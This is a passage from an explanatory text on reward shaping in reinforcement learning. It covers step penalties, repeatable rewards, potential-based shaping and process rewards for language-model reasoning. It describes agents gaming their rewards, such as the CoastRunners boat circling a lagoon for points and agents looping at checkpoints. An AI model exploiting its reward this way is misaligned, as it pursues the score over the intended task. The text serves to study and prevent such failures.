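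The penalty also makes mistakes easier to detect by widening the *action gap*, the difference in value between the best action and the second best. At the start of the row, with γ = 0.95, a goal reward of 1 has a present value of 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.0485. A wasted move delays the reward by one step and reduces its present value by 5%, about 0.0024. Under the step penalty, a wasted move adds one more penalty at the end, which lowers the value by the full 0.0485. An agent with noisy value estimates will detect the larger difference sooner.

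Sowerby and colleagues placed a subgoal at every third state and found that this helped only when the subgoal rewards were the right size. When each subgoal gave −0.7 and all other non-goal states gave −1, the agent learned more slowly than with only a step penalty and a goal reward. It learned much faster when subgoals closer to the goal gave higher rewards. Giving each state its own reward could also work badly, as a version with an action gap near zero performed much worse.

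Sowerby and colleagues found these amounts with a linear program that makes the intended action in each state better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. On a small grid with a goal and a lava pit, the program's rewards led to 88,364 correct choices in 100,000 steps, compared with 83,666 for the usual hand-written rewards. But the program needs the intended action for every state as input, so a designer who can use it has already solved the task. Guessing is impractical too, since only 0.05% of about ten million random reward functions for this grid made the intended policy optimal.

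### Finishing most of the parts

Guestrin and colleagues' house-building agent earns a reward for each completed job. Suppose it receives 1 at the end of the contract for each of plumbing, wiring and painting that it has finished. One plan is certain to finish exactly two jobs, so it earns 2. Another finishes all three with probability 0.6 and otherwise none, so its expected reward is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The agent chooses the first plan, even though only the second can produce a finished house.

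Changing the weights of the jobs does not help if the agent can choose which two jobs to finish. If the three weights add up to S, the gamble is worth 0.6S, so it beats a plan that omits one job only if that job's weight is more than 0.4S. To beat all three such plans, every job would need a weight above 0.4S, which is impossible because the weights would then add up to more than 1.2S. With n jobs, separate rewards can make the gamble better than every plan that omits one job only if the gamble's chance of success is above 1 − 1/n, which is 67% for three jobs and 95% for twenty.

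A bonus b for the finished house can reverse the choice, because its scope includes all three jobs. The gamble is then worth 0.6(3 + b), which exceeds 2 when b is above 1/3. A less likely gamble needs a larger bonus, so b must be above 17 if the gamble succeeds 10% of the time, and above 197 if it succeeds 1% of the time. Whatever the fixed bonus, the agent still prefers two certain jobs when the chance of finishing the house is small enough. Making the rewards for parts small has the same effect as a large bonus. With 0.01 per job and 1 for the house, the agent takes the gamble whenever its chance of success is above about 2%.

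Andre and Teller built their soccer score this way. They ranked six kinds of success and scaled them so that each counts for more than all the lesser ones combined:

| Kind of success | Largest effect on a player's score |
|---|---|
| getting near the ball | 0.001 |
| kicking the ball | 0.01 |
| keeping the ball in the opponent's half | 0.1 |
| turning and running at least once | 1 |
| scoring goals | 10 |
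| winning instead of losing | 30 |

A win is worth 20 more than a draw, so raising the chance of winning rather than drawing by half a percentage point outweighs the whole term for keeping the ball in the opponent's half. The small terms guide teams that cannot yet score and hardly matter once they can. The team finished in the middle of the 1998 tournament, with one win, one draw and one loss in its group. That result doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring scheme, because the programs also started with simple hand-written routines for running and kicking and had to pass a series of increasingly difficult test matches.

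In Andre and Teller's reward scheme for soccer players, kicking the ball could never make up for a lost goal. Their paper does not report the behaviour described in a popular story about rewards for progress, in which players stay next to the ball and touch it repeatedly to collect a bonus.

### Rewards that the agent can collect repeatedly

The ball story does describe a real danger. Suppose a checkpoint on the way to a goal pays 1 each time the agent enters it. An agent standing on the checkpoint can step off and back on, which earns 1 every second step, or walk to the goal, which pays 10 on the third step and ends the episode. With γ = 0.95, the two returns are

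$$\text{looping: } \gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} \approx 9.74 \qquad \text{finishing: } 10\gamma^2 \approx 9.03$$

The best policy is to loop forever. To prevent this, the reward at the goal must exceed 1 / (γ(1 − γ²)), which is 10.8 at γ = 0.95, 50.8 at γ = 0.99, and about 501 at γ = 0.999. A reward of 20 is therefore enough at γ = 0.95 but not at γ = 0.99. Raising the discount factor to make the agent give more weight to a distant goal can thus cause the loop.

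The evenly rewarded subgoals in the row of 60 states came close to this failure. At γ = 0.95, walking from the first subgoal to the goal has a return of −17.03, and stepping back and forth at the subgoal forever has a return of −17.08. With a subgoal reward of −0.68 instead of −0.7, stepping back and forth would have been better. Rising rewards work so well there because the next subgoal always gives a higher reward than the one the agent could return to.

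The best-known loop comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen (2016) quotes their description of the first experiments in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture about a paper of the same name. The agent received a reward for progress towards the goal and no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Each lap brings the bicycle 40 to 100 metres closer to a distant goal and then takes it just as far away, and only the approach affects the reward.

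Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of states. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. A move forward then gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so moving forward and back yields a net reward of 1. Without discounting, the agent can collect more than any goal reward by repeating this long enough. Discounting limits the gain. With three ordinary moves before the one that reaches the goal, going straight there is worth about 103 at γ = 0.99, and moving back and forth is worth about 51. At γ = 0.999, going straight is worth about 106 and moving back and forth about 501.

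A similar loop can occur when nobody has added a reward to guide the agent. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used this score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. In practice, the points for targets were intermediate rewards that had replaced the task reward, so there was no reward for finishing that a designer could have raised.

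Zhai and colleagues give an even simpler case, in which the agent collects 100 at every step by walking into a wall beside the subgoal and never reaches a goal worth 10. They recommend keeping repeatable rewards small, and cite the reward function of an agent for the strategy game Dota 2. That function gives 5 for a win, between 2.25 and 4.5 for destroying a tower, and 0.006 for each unit of gold gained. Each tower can be destroyed only once, but the agent can keep gaining gold. Before discounting, 834 units of gold add up to slightly more than a win, so whether 0.006 is small depends on how much gold the agent can collect.

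The agent gains nothing by looping if the penalty for leaving the checkpoint cancels the reward for entering it, after adjusting for discounting. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces several well-known shaping failures to rewards without this property.

### Bonuses that the agent can collect only once

Rewarding each checkpoint only once also stops the loop. But a reward for the first visit depends on the past, so the state has to record whether the agent has already received it. In a factored MDP, this takes one extra binary variable per checkpoint. The variable's only parents are its previous value and the agent's location, so its conditional probability table stays small. Some tasks already have this record in the state. In Pac-Man, for example, the state includes which pellets remain.

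A bonus that the agent can collect only once can still make a detour worthwhile. Suppose the agent is again three steps from a goal worth 10, and a bonus lies one step off the route. Fetching the bonus and coming back delays the goal by two steps. With γ = 0.95, this reduces the goal's present value from 9.03 to 8.15, so any bonus above 0.88 makes up for the delay.

Zhai and colleagues observed such a detour in a maze with four locked doors. The shortest route to the exit takes 12 steps and passes few doors, while a longer route has more keys and doors, each worth 2. When the exit reward was 10, agents with γ = 0.9 settled on a 24-step route. The twelve extra steps reduce its present value by only 2.25, less than the additional keys and doors are worth. When the exit reward was 1,000, the reduction was 225, and the agents eventually took the short route.

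However, they took much longer to find it. After 150 training episodes, agents in both versions reached the exit in almost every trial, taking 23 to 25 steps on average. With the larger exit reward, the average fell to 13 steps only after 1,550 episodes. The agents quickly learned to reach the exit with the subgoal rewards, but needed ten times as many episodes to stop taking the detour. A designer who only needs the agent to reach the exit could stop training early.

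### Rewards and penalties for each step

A bonus for every step an agent survives can discourage it from reaching the goal, even though it must survive to get there. If reaching the goal ends the episode, it also ends the bonuses. An agent that can finish now gets a reward G, while one that waits a step for a bonus b and then finishes gets b + γG. Waiting is better whenever b exceeds (1 − γ)G. For a goal worth 10, that threshold is 0.5 at γ = 0.95 and 0.1 at γ = 0.99. The agent faces the same choice at the next step, so if it prefers to wait once, it will keep waiting and never finish.

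Adding an intermediate reward can make an agent much worse at its task. The Pac-Man agents received 10 for winning, −10 for losing and 1 per pellet. When Zhai and colleagues added 1 for each step survived, the win rate after 2,500 episodes dropped from 98.4% to 12.9%. The agent concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and the ghost eventually caught it.

Step penalties have the opposite effect and make the agent hurry, which is one reason they work well in the row of 60 states, where only the goal ends the episode. If the agent can also end the episode by failing, it may prefer to fail, just as the office robot had a reason to switch itself off. A penalty of 1 for each of 59 steps has a present value of 19.0 at γ = 0.95. An agent that could crash immediately for a penalty of 15 would do so instead of walking to the goal, unless the goal reward had a present value of more than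 about 4. A reward of 1 at the goal has a present value of only 0.05 at the start.

A penalty in a single state can have the same result. Zhai and colleagues consider a goal with a reward of 10 that the agent can reach only by passing through an unfavourable state. If that state gives −1, the agent still goes to the goal. If it gives −10, the agent avoids the state and never reaches the goal, because the goal's reward comes later and is discounted to less than 10.

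### The worth of a partial step

Intermediate rewards are still useful despite these failures. *Evolving Team Darwin United* and the maze experiments depend on them, and *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has rewarded progress directly, which can change the best policy. The amounts are hard to choose because a fixed reward per step of progress has to represent a value that varies.

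In the house example, suppose that each unfinished job will succeed with the same probability, independently of the others, and that only a finished house has any value. Completing a job then raises the chance of a finished house by the following amounts:

| Chance that each remaining job succeeds | First job completed | Second job completed | Third job completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
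| 90% | 0.081 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

At 90%, the three amounts are similar, and equal rewards per job are a fair approximation. At 50%, the last job is worth four times as much as the first. Equal rewards therefore suit a reliable agent better than a beginner, although the beginner needs the guidance more. If the wiring has failed beyond repair, finishing the plumbing is worth nothing, but the agent still receives a local reward of 1 for it because that reward's scope does not include the wiring.

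The value of a step also depends on what the agent does next. Entering the checkpoint has some value if the agent then walks to the goal and none if it turns back, but a local reward that depends only on the present location is the same in both cases. As the agent's skill improves during training, the true values move from the first row of the table towards the second, while the written reward stays the same.

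Delay has a similar effect. In the row of 60 states, the first step towards a goal worth 1 raises the goal's present value by about 0.0026, and the last step by 0.05. Subgoal rewards that increase along the way match this pattern more closely than equal rewards do.

An exact reward for a partial step would equal the resulting change in expected return from the task reward. This change generally depends on many more state variables than the local rewards meant to approximate it. Calculating it requires the original task's value function, which the designer does not have until the task is solved.

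## Adding intermediate rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

The exact value of a partial step is out of the designer's reach until the task is solved, but a rough guess is still usable if the agent has to give back whatever the guess pays it. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to arrange this. The designer assigns each state x a number Φ(x), its *potential*, which expresses how promising the state looks. On every move from x to x′, the agent then receives the task reward plus

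$$F(x, x') = \gamma\,\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)$$

In *potential-based shaping*, the designer gives each state a potential, a number that represents how promising the state is. The agent gains reward when it moves to a clearly more promising state and loses reward when it moves to a less promising one. The best policy stays the same whatever potentials the designer chooses, as long as later losses eventually cancel the gains in full.

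### Why the additions cancel

The agent at the checkpoint preferred stepping off and on forever, for 1 per entry, to walking to a goal worth 10. Now replace that payment with a potential of 1 at the checkpoint and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 0.95, entering the checkpoint pays 0.95 and leaving it costs 1. An agent that starts on the checkpoint has these returns:

| Behaviour | Task reward only | With 1 per entry | With the potential |
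|---|---|---|---|
| step off and on forever | 0 | 9.74 | −1 |
| walk to the goal | 9.03 | 9.03 | 8.03 |

The first step off adds a reward of −1. Stepping back on adds 0.95 one move later, which is worth 0.9025 when discounted to the start. The next step off adds −1 two moves from the start, which is worth −0.9025, so the two cancel. Every later pair cancels in the same way, leaving a total of −1. Walking to the goal also adds −1, so it is still better by 9.03.

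The same cancellation happens along any sequence of states:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(x_T) - \Phi(x_0)$$

Each state between the first and the last contributes its potential once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the term for the last state shrinks to zero as T grows. Every run from $x_0$ therefore has a return that is lower by exactly Φ($x_0$), whatever the agent did. Averaging over runs gives, for every policy π,

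$$V'_\pi(x) = V_\pi(x) - \Phi(x), \qquad Q'_\pi(x,a) = Q_\pi(x,a) - \Phi(x)$$

where the primes mark values under the shaped reward. All actions in a state shift by the same amount, so their order cannot change. Because this is true of every policy and not only the best one, Klassen notes, shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. A policy that falls 0.5 short of the optimum under the shaped reward falls 0.5 short under the task reward.

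Single moves can still have positive shaping rewards. In the undiscounted row of states that Klassen uses, a bonus of 3 per forward move let an agent keep gaining reward by going forward and back forever. Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 keep that bonus and add a penalty of 3 for each backward move. Going forward and back then yields 2 − 4 = −2, the same total as without shaping.

### Local potentials for a joint goal

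A potential can be a sum of functions with small scopes, just like a reward. If $\Phi(x) = \sum_k \Phi_k(x[C_k])$, then

$$F(x, x') = \sum_k \big[\gamma\,\Phi_k(x'[C_k]) - \Phi_k(x[C_k])\big]$$

Each term reads the variables in one scope, now and at the next step. For the ring of machines, let the potential be the number of working machines. With γ = 0.95, each machine then adds one of four amounts to the reward:

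| Machine now | Machine at the next step | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| failed | working | +0.95 |
| working | working | −0.05 |
| working | failed | −1 |
| failed | failed | 0 |

A planner that needs the reward as a function of the current state and action can replace $\Phi_k(x'[C_k])$ with its backprojection. A potential built from the planning linear program's own basis functions doesn't help the program, because the weights change to cancel it. Shaping is meant for learning algorithms, which aren't given the model.

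The house-building agent shows why this form suits a goal that depends on many variables. When rewarded for each job, it chose two certain jobs over a 60% chance of completing all three. If instead only a finished house earns a reward of 1, the potential can be set to 1 per completed job and drop to 0 when the contract ends. The agent then receives 0.95 as soon as it completes a job, so it can learn early in training which actions help. By the end of the contract, negative rewards have cancelled these intermediate rewards. Ignoring the small discount on the task reward, the safe plan is worth 0 and the gamble 0.6.

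A sum of separate terms that would rank the plans wrongly as a reward can be used as a potential without changing the best policy, so the designer doesn't have to find out which variables must share a term. A potential that ignores how the jobs interact may waste training time, but it cannot make a house left two-thirds finished the best outcome.

Ng and colleagues used a potential of this kind for a grid in which the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal. The state records which flags it has. According to Klassen, the potential was

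$$\Phi = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\, t$$

where n is the number of flags collected and t an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. Each flag raises the potential by t/5, however far away it was, so this potential is a constant plus one equal term per flag. The task reward still depends on the whole sequence.

Local shaping terms also keep separate value estimates easy to interpret. If each term has its own learner and all learners evaluate the shared policy, the k-th term's estimate converges to −$\Phi_k$ for every action, so it does not help explain why the agent prefers one action to another. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and Mason, 2017) proves that when designers keep the local rewards as separate objectives instead of adding them up, shaping does not change the Pareto front, which is the set of outcomes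 that no policy can improve on one objective without doing worse on another.

### The ideal potential

If Φ equals the optimal value function V\*, the agent can solve the shaped problem by comparing only the average immediate rewards of actions. The optimal value of every state is zero, and an action's average reward is the negative of the return that the agent loses by taking it. The best action therefore has an average reward of 0, and every worse action has a negative one.

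Suppose that only machine 2 has failed in the ring of four machines. The task reward at this step is the same for every action. The table compares the optimal action, rebooting machine 2, with two alternatives. Its last column uses the linear program's approximation, 67.5 + 1.82 × (number of working machines), as the potential.

| Action | Shortfall in immediate reward, no shaping | With Φ = V\* | With Φ = the approximation |
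|---|---|---|---|
| reboot machine 3 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| do nothing | 0 | 2.63 | 1.65 |

The designer doesn't have V\* before the task is solved, but the approximation has the right order here and costs little to compute.

The approximation ranks machines 2 and 3 in the wrong order when both have failed. Shaping then makes the immediate reward for rebooting machine 3 higher by 0.04 on average, although rebooting machine 2 is better by 0.66 in the long run. An administrator who acts directly on the approximation keeps making this mistake. An agent that uses the approximation as a potential can correct the mistake, because the shaped return is still 0.66 higher for rebooting machine 2. This is the main reason to prefer a potential to a policy based on the same approximation.

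Designers usually use simpler estimates of V\*. Ng and colleagues, for example, used a plain grid with a reward of −1 per step, where an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. They reasoned that each attempt makes about 0.8 steps of progress, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tried half that amount.

Another option is to estimate the potential from experience. For software agents on multi-turn tasks, *PGPO* (2026) computes potentials from groups of attempts that share a state and uses their one-step differences to assign credit to individual steps. The classical guarantee assumes fixed potentials added to a reward, so it does not automatically apply to this method. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which agents used their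 own value estimates as the potential, which helped in some environments and slowed learning in others.

### Which other changes are safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward F(x, a, x′) is not a potential difference, then there are transition probabilities and a task reward for which adding F makes a suboptimal policy optimal. A designer who wants a guarantee without assuming anything about the dynamics or the task reward can therefore add only potential differences. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant also leaves the best policy unchanged.

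A bonus that does not come from a potential can change the best policy. Suppose two doors connect the same two rooms, and a designer adds a reward of 0.2 for using the left one. No potential can produce this bonus, because a potential adds the same amount to any two moves that start and end in the same states. If the task reward is 0.1 higher for the right door, the bonus makes the left door the best choice.

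Other bonuses can still be harmless in a given task, despite the theorem. If the designer knows that the values of the two doors always differ by at least 0.3, the bonus of 0.2 leaves the best policy unchanged. One-time subgoal rewards are also safe in tasks where, as Zhai and colleagues assume, every route passes the same subgoals in the same order. These cases rely on the designer's knowledge of the task, but not all such knowledge makes more bonuses safe. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that potential differences remain the only safe additions even with certain kinds of information about the transitions.

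When the task is completely known, many more changes are safe. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of each task. The Bellman equation indicates what such a condition looks like. A new reward R′ has the same optimal actions in every state if there are numbers Ψ(x) such that

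$$R'(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\,\Psi(x') \le \Psi(x)$$

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. The numbers Ψ(x) are then the optimal values under R′. For example, the designer could penalise every inferior reboot in the ring by any amount. To use this freedom, however, the designer must already know which reboots are inferior.

Skalse and colleagues mainly study rewards that an algorithm infers from data, such as expert demonstrations. Several rewards usually fit the data equally well, which does no harm if they all lead to the same optimal policies. This also matters when comparing two handwritten rewards, which can look very different yet differ only by potential-based shaping. *Calculus on MDPs* picks one standard reward from each such family, so that a measure of distance between rewards can ignore shaping.

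Exploration bonuses, which reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, are common but usually lack the potential form. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, warn that these bonuses can change the set of optimal policies. Their correction leaves each bonus in place until the last step of the episode, then subtracts an amount that cancels their whole discounted sum. This deduction is very large in a long episode. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, it is about 23,000 times the present value of the bonuses at the start.

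Bahrpeyma describes two later methods by the same group. One lets the designer spread the deductions over the episode, as long as they fully cancel every bonus by the end. The other, from 2025, uses the learner's own value estimates to adjust each bonus so that actions that are worse for the task stay worse. This method kept the benefit of exploration bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, where earlier corrections did no better than learning without a bonus. Its guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy, and the quality of the correction is limited by the accuracy of the value estimates.

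### Potentials where an episode ends

In an episode that stops after N steps, the sum of shaping rewards is $\gamma^N \Phi(x_N) - \Phi(x_0)$, and the first term no longer vanishes. The agent's actions affect where and when the episode ends, so this term can change the best policy.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the agent starts from a state with potential 0 and γ = 0.95, the shaped reward is 950 for entering the first and 109.5 for entering the second. The agent therefore chooses the state with zero reward, as it would for any discount factor above 10/99.

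The house-building agent would have the same problem if the potential were 5 per completed job and the designer forgot to reset it when the contract ended. Ignoring discounting, the safe plan would be worth 10 and the gamble 0.6 × (15 + 1) = 9.6, so the agent would again settle for two jobs.

To fix this, Grześ sets the potential to zero in the state where an episode stops. That state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. He had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward for the last move, but that only shifts the problem to the states just before the end.

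Grześ's rule also applies to episodes that stop at a time limit. Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead keep the usual potential there, since the task has not ended. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the discounted potential left over at the end is at most 4% of the largest potential. The potential at the limit should be zero if the learner treats the future after it as worth nothing, while the usual potential is consistent with a learner that estimates the value of continuing. Planners that look only a few steps ahead keep the leftover potential because it stands in for the rewards beyond their horizon.

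When the potential is zero at the end of an episode and negative elsewhere, every move that ends the episode earns a positive shaping reward, even if the agent dies. This happens when the designer uses minus the distance to the goal as the potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that, in a grid with lava, an agent halfway to the goal gets about +0.5 for stepping into the lava and at most about +0.12 for a step towards the goal. The full return is still higher for reaching the goal, but an agent that has just started learning reacts mostly to the immediate reward. In their experiments, this potential more than doubled the number of deaths early in training.

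### Discount factors and changing potentials

The γ in the shaping reward must be the same γ that the learner uses. If the designer writes γ′ instead, an extra reward of (γ′ − γ)Φ(x′) remains at every step after the other shaping terms cancel. The most common mistake is to add the plain difference Φ(x′) − Φ(x), which sets γ′ = 1 and gives the agent a small extra reward for every step it spends in a promising state. Suppose the checkpoint has a potential of 10, the agent can stand still there, and γ = 0.95. With the plain difference, standing still forever yields 0, while walking to the goal yields −10 from shaping plus 9.03 from the original reward, or −0.97. With the correct formula, each step of standing still yields −0.5, for a discounted total of −10, so walking is better by 9.03, as it is without shaping.

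*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its rewards, generated by a language model, also lack the discount correction and may penalize standing still. It therefore does not claim that they are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

Potentials may change during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that the cancellation survives if each state's potential is the one that applied when the agent arrived there:

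$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(x', t') - \Phi(x, t)$$

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent reached x and x′. Suppose the agent enters the checkpoint while its potential is 1, and the designer raises it to 5 before the agent leaves. The agent should pay 1 on leaving, because that is the potential it was paid for. Code that looks up the current potential would charge 5. The potentials themselves need never settle, and Devlin and Kudenko demonstrate the result with random ones that keep changing.

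Many modern learners store past moves and train on them repeatedly, which makes the pairing harder. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards. If the program recomputes only the arrival potential, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee is lost. If it recomputes both potentials with the current function, each version of the reward is valid shaping, but the learning problem changes with every update, and the theory offers little guidance on how well the learner then learns. This matters for methods such as the one in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which relies on Devlin and Kudenko's result to keep improving a learned potential throughout training.

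### Shaping as a set of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two Q-learners with the same experiences. The first receives shaping rewards as well as the task reward and starts with Q-values of 0. The second receives only the task reward and starts with Q(x, a) = Φ(x). Both change their Q-values by the same amounts at every step.

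The checkpoint shows why. When the agent first enters it, the shaped learner receives a reward of 0.95 and values the next state at 0, so its new estimate is 0.95. The unshaped learner receives no reward but already values the next state at 1, so its new estimate is also 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. When the agent leaves, the shaped learner receives a shaping reward of −1. The unshaped learner receives no reward and reaches a state worth 0, although it had valued the checkpoint at 1. Both lower their estimates by the same fraction of 1. The two learners' Q-values always differ by exactly Φ(x), which is the same for every action in a state. Learners that choose actions by comparing the Q-values within a state, as nearly all do, therefore behave identically.

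A designer whose learner stores its values in a table can get the same effect as shaping by initializing the table with Φ. Devlin and Kudenko prove that this equivalence fails when the potential changes during training, because the starting values cannot reflect later changes. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it holds for neural networks, where updating one state's value affects others.

Wiewiora's result also explains why the level of a potential matters. Starting values that are too high lead a Q-learner to try new actions, as with the step penalty in the row of 60 states. A potential that underestimates the true values lacks this effect and can make learning much slower than one that overestimates them.

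Adding a constant c to every potential except those of terminal states, which stay at zero, does not change the ranking of policies when every episode runs to its natural end. But it is equivalent to raising all the starting values by c, and it lowers the reward on each ordinary step by (1 − γ)c. Bahrpeyma cites experiments from 2025 in which such a shift measurably improved learning with neural networks. Grześ reports that algorithms that explore by assuming the best about unfamiliar states keep their guarantees if Φ is at least V\* everywhere. The linear program's approximation meets this condition when the model behind it is correct.

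### How much faster the agent learns

The cancellation argument does not guarantee anything about how fast the agent learns. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily, even though the best policy stays the same. The paper proposes potentials based on a language model's judgements, but its pilot experiment ran without the shaping to save computation, so the experiment provides no evidence that these potentials help.

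Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, prove that a different use of the same kind of guess speeds up learning. They assume the designer has a function Ṽ and a factor β such that V\* never exceeds βṼ. Their learner builds a model from experience and adds an exploration bonus for actions it has seldom tried. It shrinks these bonuses where Ṽ is small and caps its value estimates at βṼ, rather than adding a difference of potentials to the reward.

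The cap can rule out whole regions. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle, a good Ṽ rules out finding anything valuable in one half, so the agent has to explore only the other. Regret from the ruled-out states grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes T, while regret from the rest grows with √T. Going from 10,000 episodes to a million multiplies √T by 10 but log T by only 1.5. If Ṽ is too loose, it rules out nothing and this part of the gain disappears. Gupta and colleagues also observe that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and mostly write rewards that may bias the result.

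Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested potential-based shaping in 160 training runs, with ten random seeds per condition. Their agents saw only a small area around themselves and learned with PPO, a widely used method that adjusts a neural network's action probabilities. In one 9 × 9 grid, a line of lava with a single gap separated the agent from the goal. The potentials used either the straight-line distance to the goal or the length of the shortest open path.

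The shortest-path potential sped up learning in the lava grid. It raised the area under the learning curve by 0.27 to 0.39 compared with both no shaping and the straight-line potential, and the straight-line potential did no better than no shaping. Both potentials leave the best policy unchanged, so the difference comes entirely from how well they describe the way to the goal. But computing the shortest path requires a map, which the agent lacks and the designer may lack too.

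The experiment also included a bonus that rewarded progress but did not penalize moving back. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculated that an agent stepping back and forth between two cells forever would collect about 2.0 from this bonus, while the task reward for reaching the goal is below 1. None of the 20 agents trained with the bonus learned the task.

In a second grid, with a wall instead of lava, some agents with the smallest view and the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned. One possible cause was the potential's negative sign, which gives an agent that stands still a small positive reward, (γ − 1)Φ, at every step. Over a full episode of 324 steps at the starting distance, these rewards add up to 3.24 before discounting, compared with about 0.1 in a successful episode of 20 steps. Shifting the potential so that standing still gave a negative reward did not stop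 the loops, so the positive rewards alone cannot explain them.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Shaping does not change how policies rank by exact return, but a learner works with estimates and stops after a limited time. The potential affects which imperfect policy it has by then. An administrator trained briefly with the approximate potential may still reboot machine 3 when machines 2 and 3 have failed, because that gives the higher immediate reward. With several learning agents, the effect can be permanent. Shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own, but Devlin and Kudenko point out that it can change which equilibrium the agents reach, since it changes what they try first.

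Potential-based shaping also preserves any mistake in the task reward. Suppose the designers of the CoastRunners agent, which circled for points instead of finishing the race, had added a potential for progress along the course. This might have helped an untrained agent find its way, but circling would have remained the better policy by exactly the same margin. To make finishing the best policy, they would have had to add a reward that was not potential-based.

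## Rewarding intermediate steps when training language models

Developers who train language models on mathematics can usually write a better task reward than the CoastRunners score, because a program can check whether the final answer is correct. But even a long solution then gets only one reward. Scoring each step gives earlier guidance but reintroduces the difficulty of joint goals, since one wrong step can ruin a solution even if all the others are right.

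### Text generation as a decision process

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) treat a written solution as an MDP in which each action is one step of reasoning. The state is the prompt plus the steps so far. Writing a step adds it to the state, so all the randomness comes from the model's choices. When the model uses tools or talks to a user, the tool outputs and user replies also enter the state. In these settings the model often lacks information it needs, such as the diagnosis of a patient it is questioning.

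An *outcome reward* scores the whole response, for example with 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. A *process reward* scores one step. It usually comes from a *process reward model*, a second language model trained to judge steps. This model scores each step using only the prompt and the response up to the end of that step.

Cheng and colleagues describe two influential efforts from 2023. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues had people label each step of many solutions as correct or incorrect, which produced the dataset PRM800K. Wang and colleagues avoided manual labeling by having a model complete a solution many times from a given step and scoring the step based on the results. Such a score estimates the value of the solution so far, so adding the scores over ten steps counts the same eventual success ten times. Potential-based shaping would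 reward only changes in that estimate from one step to the next.

Both groups used their judges to choose among finished answers, and judges are good at this. Given 1,024 answers to each problem in the MATH benchmark, Cheng and colleagues' own judge chose a correct one for 62.6% of problems. The most common answer was correct for 57.4% of problems, and a single attempt was correct for 42.4%.

### Why adding up step scores misleads

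When researchers rank answers this way, they typically rate an answer by its lowest step score. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, adds rewards up. The two rules can disagree completely. The last column below treats each score as the independent probability that the step is correct:

| Solution | Sum | Average | Lowest score | Chance that every step is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ten steps at 0.6 | 6.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6% |
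| three steps at 0.95 | 2.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 86% |
| nine steps at 1 and one at 0 | 9.00 | 0.90 | 0 | 0% |

The sum ranks the three solutions in exactly the wrong order. As long as scores are positive, every further step adds to the total. Negative scores would instead favour short answers. The average removes this dependence on length, but still ranks the solution with one fatal error above one with three steps at 0.85.

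The lowest score can also rank solutions differently from the joint probability. It ranks ten steps at 0.9 above three steps at 0.85, although the longer solution is entirely correct only 35% of the time and the shorter one 61%. But padding a solution with extra steps cannot raise its lowest score, and good steps cannot make up for a bad one.

### Training on the weakest step

Cheng and colleagues carried the minimum over into training. In their method, the return from a step is the lowest score in the solution if that lowest score is still to come or belongs to the step itself. Steps after the weakest one get 0. Suppose a judge scores four steps, of which the third is wrong:

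| Step | Score | Return under the sum | Return under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

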